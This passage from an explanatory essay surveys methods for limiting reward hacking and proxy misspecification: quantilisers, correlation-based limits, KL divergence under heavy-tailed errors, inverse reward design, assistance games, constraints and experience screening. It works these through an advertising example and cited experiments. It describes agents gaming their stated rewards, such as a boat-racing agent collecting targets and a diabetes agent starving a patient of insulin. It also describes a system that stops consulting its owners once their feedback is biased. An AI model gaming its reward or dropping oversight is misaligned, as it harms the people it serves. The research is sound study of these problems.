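| Sales and goodwill | 6.12 | 5 | 6.12 | 17.25 |
| Sales and charity work | 5.59 | 5.59 | 6.12 | 17.30 |
| Sales and goodwill | 5.86 | 5.59 | 5.86 | 17.32 |

After three rounds, utility matches its maximum to two decimal places, although no single reward ever covered all three attributes.

To do this, the owners have to see the level of all three attributes at every check and know how much they would value a small change in each. Valuing small changes is easier than stating a value for every possible level, so regular revision is a good remedy for wrong weights and omitted values. But the firm can't see its goodwill, so it wouldn't know when to reward it. The system also can't hold goodwill fixed without information on which ads reduce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that avoiding effects on a large and unknown set of attributes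 is hard.

### Choosing among the better ordinary actions

A principal can also make the optimiser optimise less strongly. The earlier result showed that a suitable, moderate level of optimisation pressure exists, but not how to find it. A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a more usable guarantee. It starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as the ads a human marketer might run, each with its usual probability. It then ranks them by the stated reward and picks at random from the best fraction *q*.

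Let D(*a*) be the ordinary probability of action *a*, and *h*(*a*) its hidden cost, which is zero or more. With *q* at 0.1, the quantiliser drops the worst 90% of actions and chooses each of the others ten times as often as usual. In general, it divides their probabilities by *q*, so

> expected hidden cost = (1/*q*) × sum of D(*a*) × *h*(*a*) over the best fraction *q*
>
> ≤ (1/*q*) × sum of D(*a*) × *h*(*a*) over all actions

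The second sum, which is the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour, has the same terms as the first, plus others that can't be negative. If that average is $1 and *q* is 0.1, the expected hidden cost is at most $10, and reaches $10 only if all of the hidden cost comes from the best tenth of actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that no other strategy with the same limit on hidden cost does better on the stated reward.

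This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. In the earlier example, the firm chose among 1,000 offers, 10 of them harmful discounts. Each discount scores $3 more than it is worth, so an offer picked at random has an average hidden cost of 3 cents.

| Fraction *q* | Chance of a discount | Average score | Average result per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any offer) | 1% | $0.50 | $0.47 gain |
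| 0.5 | 2% | $1.01 | $0.95 gain |
| 0.1 | 10% | $1.03 | $0.73 gain |
| 0.025 | 40% | $1.10 | $0.10 loss |
| 0.01 | 100% | $1.25 | $1.75 loss |

The best result, 95 cents, beats the 85 cents or so from the best level of optimisation pressure. The firm can also find the right *q* without testing each setting, using only the scores and the average hidden cost of its ordinary offers, which is 3 cents. Dividing that cost by *q* and subtracting the answer from the average score gives the guaranteed result, which is highest when *q* is 0.5. The average hidden cost is still hard to measure, but a firm that has made offers like these for years at least knows that it hasn't put the firm out of business.

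The guarantee assumes that the hidden effects are all costs. An average cost of $1 might instead combine large costs with large benefits, and the quantiliser could select the actions with the costs and exclude those with the benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that hidden benefits of up to $5 per action would raise the limit from $10 to $55. If hidden benefits and costs can both be of any size, only imitating ordinary behaviour gives any guarantee.

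A quantiliser limits new harm but doesn't protect benefits that the firm was getting partly by luck, such as reaching charities with its ordinary ads. If half of the clicks come from charities and the system chooses from the half most likely to lead to sales, it can lose the charities altogether.

*When to use quantilization* points out that a system that maximises the score minus a penalty for unusual actions, instead of choosing at random, tends to settle on a single action. If people ordinarily choose that action once in 10,000 times, its hidden harm could be 10,000 times the ordinary average.

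Quantilisers have a similar problem with long series of choices. If the hidden harms of separate ads add up, the limit on total harm stays at ten times the usual level. But if the harm comes from showing the same person an irritating ad three days in a row, choosing from the best tenth each day can make that sequence 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as usual. A bidding system makes millions of choices a second, so it would have to quantilise over whole campaign plans rather than single bids.

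Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, training them to imitate the highest-scoring human attempts. In one task, the stated reward was how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and the true reward was mainly how far it travelled. The quantilisers beat full optimisation on the true reward in all three tasks, but this was easy because full optimisation exploited the stated reward every time. Only one quantiliser, with *q* at 0.01 in the hopping task, did much better than plain imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilisers did somewhat worse.

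### Staying where the proxy is a good guide

A quantiliser's guarantee makes no use of how good the proxy is. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that designers pick a proxy because it goes up and down with the true reward in ordinary behaviour. If *r* is the correlation between the two, they prove that

> gain in true reward ≥ (gain in stated reward − √((1 − *r*²) × distance)) / *r*

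Both gains are improvements over ordinary behaviour, in standard deviations. The distance measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. For each situation and action, divide its new frequency by its old one, average this ratio over the new behaviour, and subtract 1. (Statisticians call the result the chi-squared divergence.)

Suppose half of the software firm's ordinary clicks score one standard deviation above the average and half score one below, and *r* is 0.8. A system that buys only the higher-scoring half buys those clicks twice as often as before, so the distance is 1. The stated reward rises by 1, and the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the system instead buys only a type of click that used to make up 1% of the total, the distance is 99, and a gain of 5 in the stated reward doesn't guarantee that the true reward rises. The theorem doesn't cover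 actions that never occurred in ordinary behaviour.

The guarantee can be made stronger. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their formula is

> gain in true reward ≥ *r* × gain in stated reward − √((1 − *r*²) × (distance − (gain in stated reward)²))

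This guarantees a gain of 0.8 for the better half of the clicks, and the firm gets exactly 0.8. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' agents beat those trained with the earlier method when both were tested under the worst such reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues' distance counts the situations an agent ends up in as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, their agent got a reward that put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. It could give slightly less insulin each time, which hardly changed its individual actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Here are the true rewards in three of their environments, where higher (less negative) is better:

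| Task | Ordinary behaviour | Optimised without a limit | Optimised with the limit | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

The limit prevented disaster in all three tasks. It also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and diabetes tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task, where the stated reward left out the political downsides of restrictions.

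Laidlaw and colleagues got these figures by using the true reward to pick the best strength for the limit. A firm could instead set the strength from *r*, but to estimate *r* it must measure the true reward in at least a sample of ordinary cases. It can do that for use by charities by checking who logs in, but not for goodwill it cannot observe.

### When rare errors are enormous

How a designer measures distance can determine whether the limit works. Developers of language models commonly use the *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio instead of the ratio itself. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting KL divergence fails if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

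For example, suppose the chance of an ordinary score above *t* is 1/*t*³. A new policy behaves normally except that 1% of its scores are above 1,000. Its average score rises by at least about 10, but its KL divergence from ordinary behaviour is only 0.15. If the policy instead scores above a million once in 100,000 times, the average again rises by at least about 10, and the divergence falls to 0.0003. If those scores are errors, the principal gains nothing, and the change barely counts against the KL limit. With a light tail, where the chance of a score above *t* is *e*^−*t*, the divergence is about 10 in both cases.

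Laidlaw and colleagues' distance does detect the first policy, giving it a value of about 100,000. But heavy-tailed errors can also spoil a quantiliser. If *q* is tiny and the errors are independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail, error produces nearly all the top scores, and the average true value of the chosen actions falls back to the ordinary average. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, choosing higher scores keeps increasing the true value.

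Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. This is only partly reassuring, because errors in real reward models are probably not independent of the true value. The software firm's errors on a single sale are bounded because a plan brings in at most $500, but predictions of a customer's lifetime value have no upper limit. Capping them would remove the extreme errors, but the system would then value all customers above the cap equally.

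### Treating the reward as evidence

So far, the optimiser has treated its reward as the definitive statement of what the principal wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the reward as evidence of what the principal wants, interpreted in light of the circumstances its designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so she leaves it out of the reward, and a robot that follows the reward literally drives into the lava.

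Their method assumes that a designer is likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the setting she is planning for:

> chance of writing this reward ∝ *e*^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in that setting)

The number β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot works backwards from the reward to the goals that would explain it. A goal that includes avoiding lava and one that doesn't lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava, so Alice's reward is equally good evidence for both.

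The software firm wrote its $25 for a download when all its downloaders were office managers (audience A). Then students (audience B) appeared, whose downloads cost only $5. The owners might have meant that any download is worth $25, or that an office manager's is worth $25 and a student's only $2.50. Both would have led to the same purchases before the students arrived, so the $25 doesn't favour either. Suppose the system starts out thinking the two equally likely. It has $1,000 to spend:

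| What the system does | If students are worth $25 | If students are worth $2.50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys from students | $4,000 gain | $500 loss | $1,750 gain |
| Stays with office managers | $250 gain | $250 gain | $250 gain |
| Asks the owners first | $4,000 gain | $250 gain | $2,125 gain |

Uncertainty alone doesn't protect the firm, because buying from students still looks better on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with cautious planning, which here means staying with office managers. The firm then gives up $3,750 if students turn out to be valuable. Asking is better than either option if it costs less than $375.

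In simulated grid worlds, the cautious robot did much better than a literal one, and it avoided lava even when the designer had built no lava detector. But the method can consider only goals that someone has given it as possibilities. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states this requirement as a prior over possible true rewards. If no goal in that prior involves charities, the system will never ask about them.

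In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan proposed a broader approach, now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine both receive the person's true reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore gains from watching the person, asking questions and accepting correction. If the owners pause a campaign, an ordinary optimiser loses reward, while a machine in an assistance game learns that something was probably wrong with the campaign.

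All of this relies on a correct model of how people reveal what they want. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) argued that keeping the reward uncertain helps when the data support several explanations, but not when people's feedback is systematically biased. Such bias can arise when raters see only part of an agent's work.

The owners' feedback on the students could be biased in this way. Suppose the system assumes that the owners approve a good audience 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, but they actually look only at the number of downloads and approve both 90% of the time. Their approval then carries no information, so the chance that students are worth $25 should stay at 50%. The system instead raises its estimate to 90% after one approval and to nearly 99% after two. It then stops being cautious and stops asking, whereas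 a system that had never asked could have stayed cautious.

### Setting a quantity instead of a price

The owners may not know what a charity's use of the software is worth to them, but they may know how much of their advertising they want to devote to charities, and they can make that share a constraint. Suppose the firm spends $20,000 a month on ads and requires at least 10% of it to be spent on reaching charities. If a sign-up costs $50, the $2,000 buys 40 sign-ups, and 16 of those charities go on to use the software. Spent on sales ads with a return of 2, the same $2,000 would have brought in $4,000 in margin. The constraint therefore costs $250 in lost margin for each charity that uses the software, which matches the owners' own figure.

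The constraint and the price no longer give the same result if costs change. Suppose a sign-up costs $100. With *c* at $100 and a target return of 2, the system pays at most $50 for a sign-up, so it buys none. With the constraint, it buys 20, and 8 charities use the software at a cost of $500 each. A price limits what the firm pays for each charity but leaves the number of charities uncertain, while a minimum share of spending keeps the ads running at an uncertain cost per charity.

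Laidlaw and colleagues remark that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and their weights. That is true, but the shift can help. Owners who can't choose between $150 and $350 may easily choose a share of 10%, and they can work out at the end of the month what price they paid. If $500 seems too much, they can lower the share.

A minimum gives the system no reason to exceed it, even if adding one more charity would cost only a dollar. The system will meet the minimum in whatever way loses the fewest sales. If the rule covers spending, the system needn't spend the money well, and if it covers sign-ups, the system may target charities that will never open the software. The separate charity campaign suggested earlier would work better, provided its reward was based on actual use.

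Constraints on actions can help even when value is hidden. The owners can ban full-page ads without measuring how many people the ads annoy. But a ban covers only the harms that someone has thought of.

### Checking what the optimiser learns

A designer can also screen what the optimiser learns from. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) first train an agent on examples that contain no exploits, so that it learns to predict rewards and judge behaviour. When the reward for a new experience differs from the agent's prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current judgement and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores worse.

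In one of Opryshko and colleagues' tasks, an agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives an undeserved 5 points each time the agent steps on it. An ordinary agent keeps returning to the cell and pushes the box down. Their new method rejects those experiences because an agent that learns from them scores worse by the standards it learned earlier. When the researchers moved the 5 points to the top, where the points didn't conflict with the goal, the method accepted them.

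If the agent's judgement of any behaviour is off by at most ε, the method never accepts an experience that would lower the true reward by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, agents trained with it did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the errors. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

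Opryshko and colleagues also asked whether a limit like Laidlaw and colleagues' could have ranked the right behaviour first in the grid worlds. In one world, no strength of the limit would have worked in any of ten runs, because the right behaviour was too far from the safe starting policy. But a much simpler method, freezing the predicted rewards after the first stage of training, also matched the true-reward agent in five of the seven tasks. The full method did better than this simpler method in the other two, where the early predictions contained errors.

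The method can't correct a mistake that the agent has learned to value. Opryshko and colleagues say it wouldn't stop the boat-racing agent from collecting targets if early training had taught the agent to value them. Similarly, the software firm's system predicts $25 for a download, so a student's download scored at $25 wouldn't trigger a check. The method would be more useful against a tracking fault that suddenly recorded ten downloads for every click.

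### Which gaps remain

The table compares the remedies against the three ways in which a reward can fall short, assuming that each works as designed.

| Remedy | Wrong weight | Omitted value | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the reward often | Corrects it, if the owners act before the system goes too far | Adds it once someone notices | No help without new observations |
| Hold unrewarded things fixed | No help | Keeps it at its current level | Works only if the system knows what affects it |
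| Quantiliser | Limits the damage | Limits new harm but can lose accidental benefits | Limits new harm that nobody can see |
| Limit based on correlation | Limits the damage near ordinary behaviour | Same, if the correlation takes it into account | Same, but the firm can't check the correlation |
| Treat the reward as evidence | Corrects it if the owners' answers are reliable | Can ask about it if it is among the possible goals | No help if the owners can't see it either |
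| Constraints | Replace an unknown price with a chosen quantity | Secure a minimum of anything the firm can measure | Prevent only harms the owners suspect |
| Screen new experiences | No help if the agent has already learned the weight | Helps only if early training taught the agent to value it | No help |
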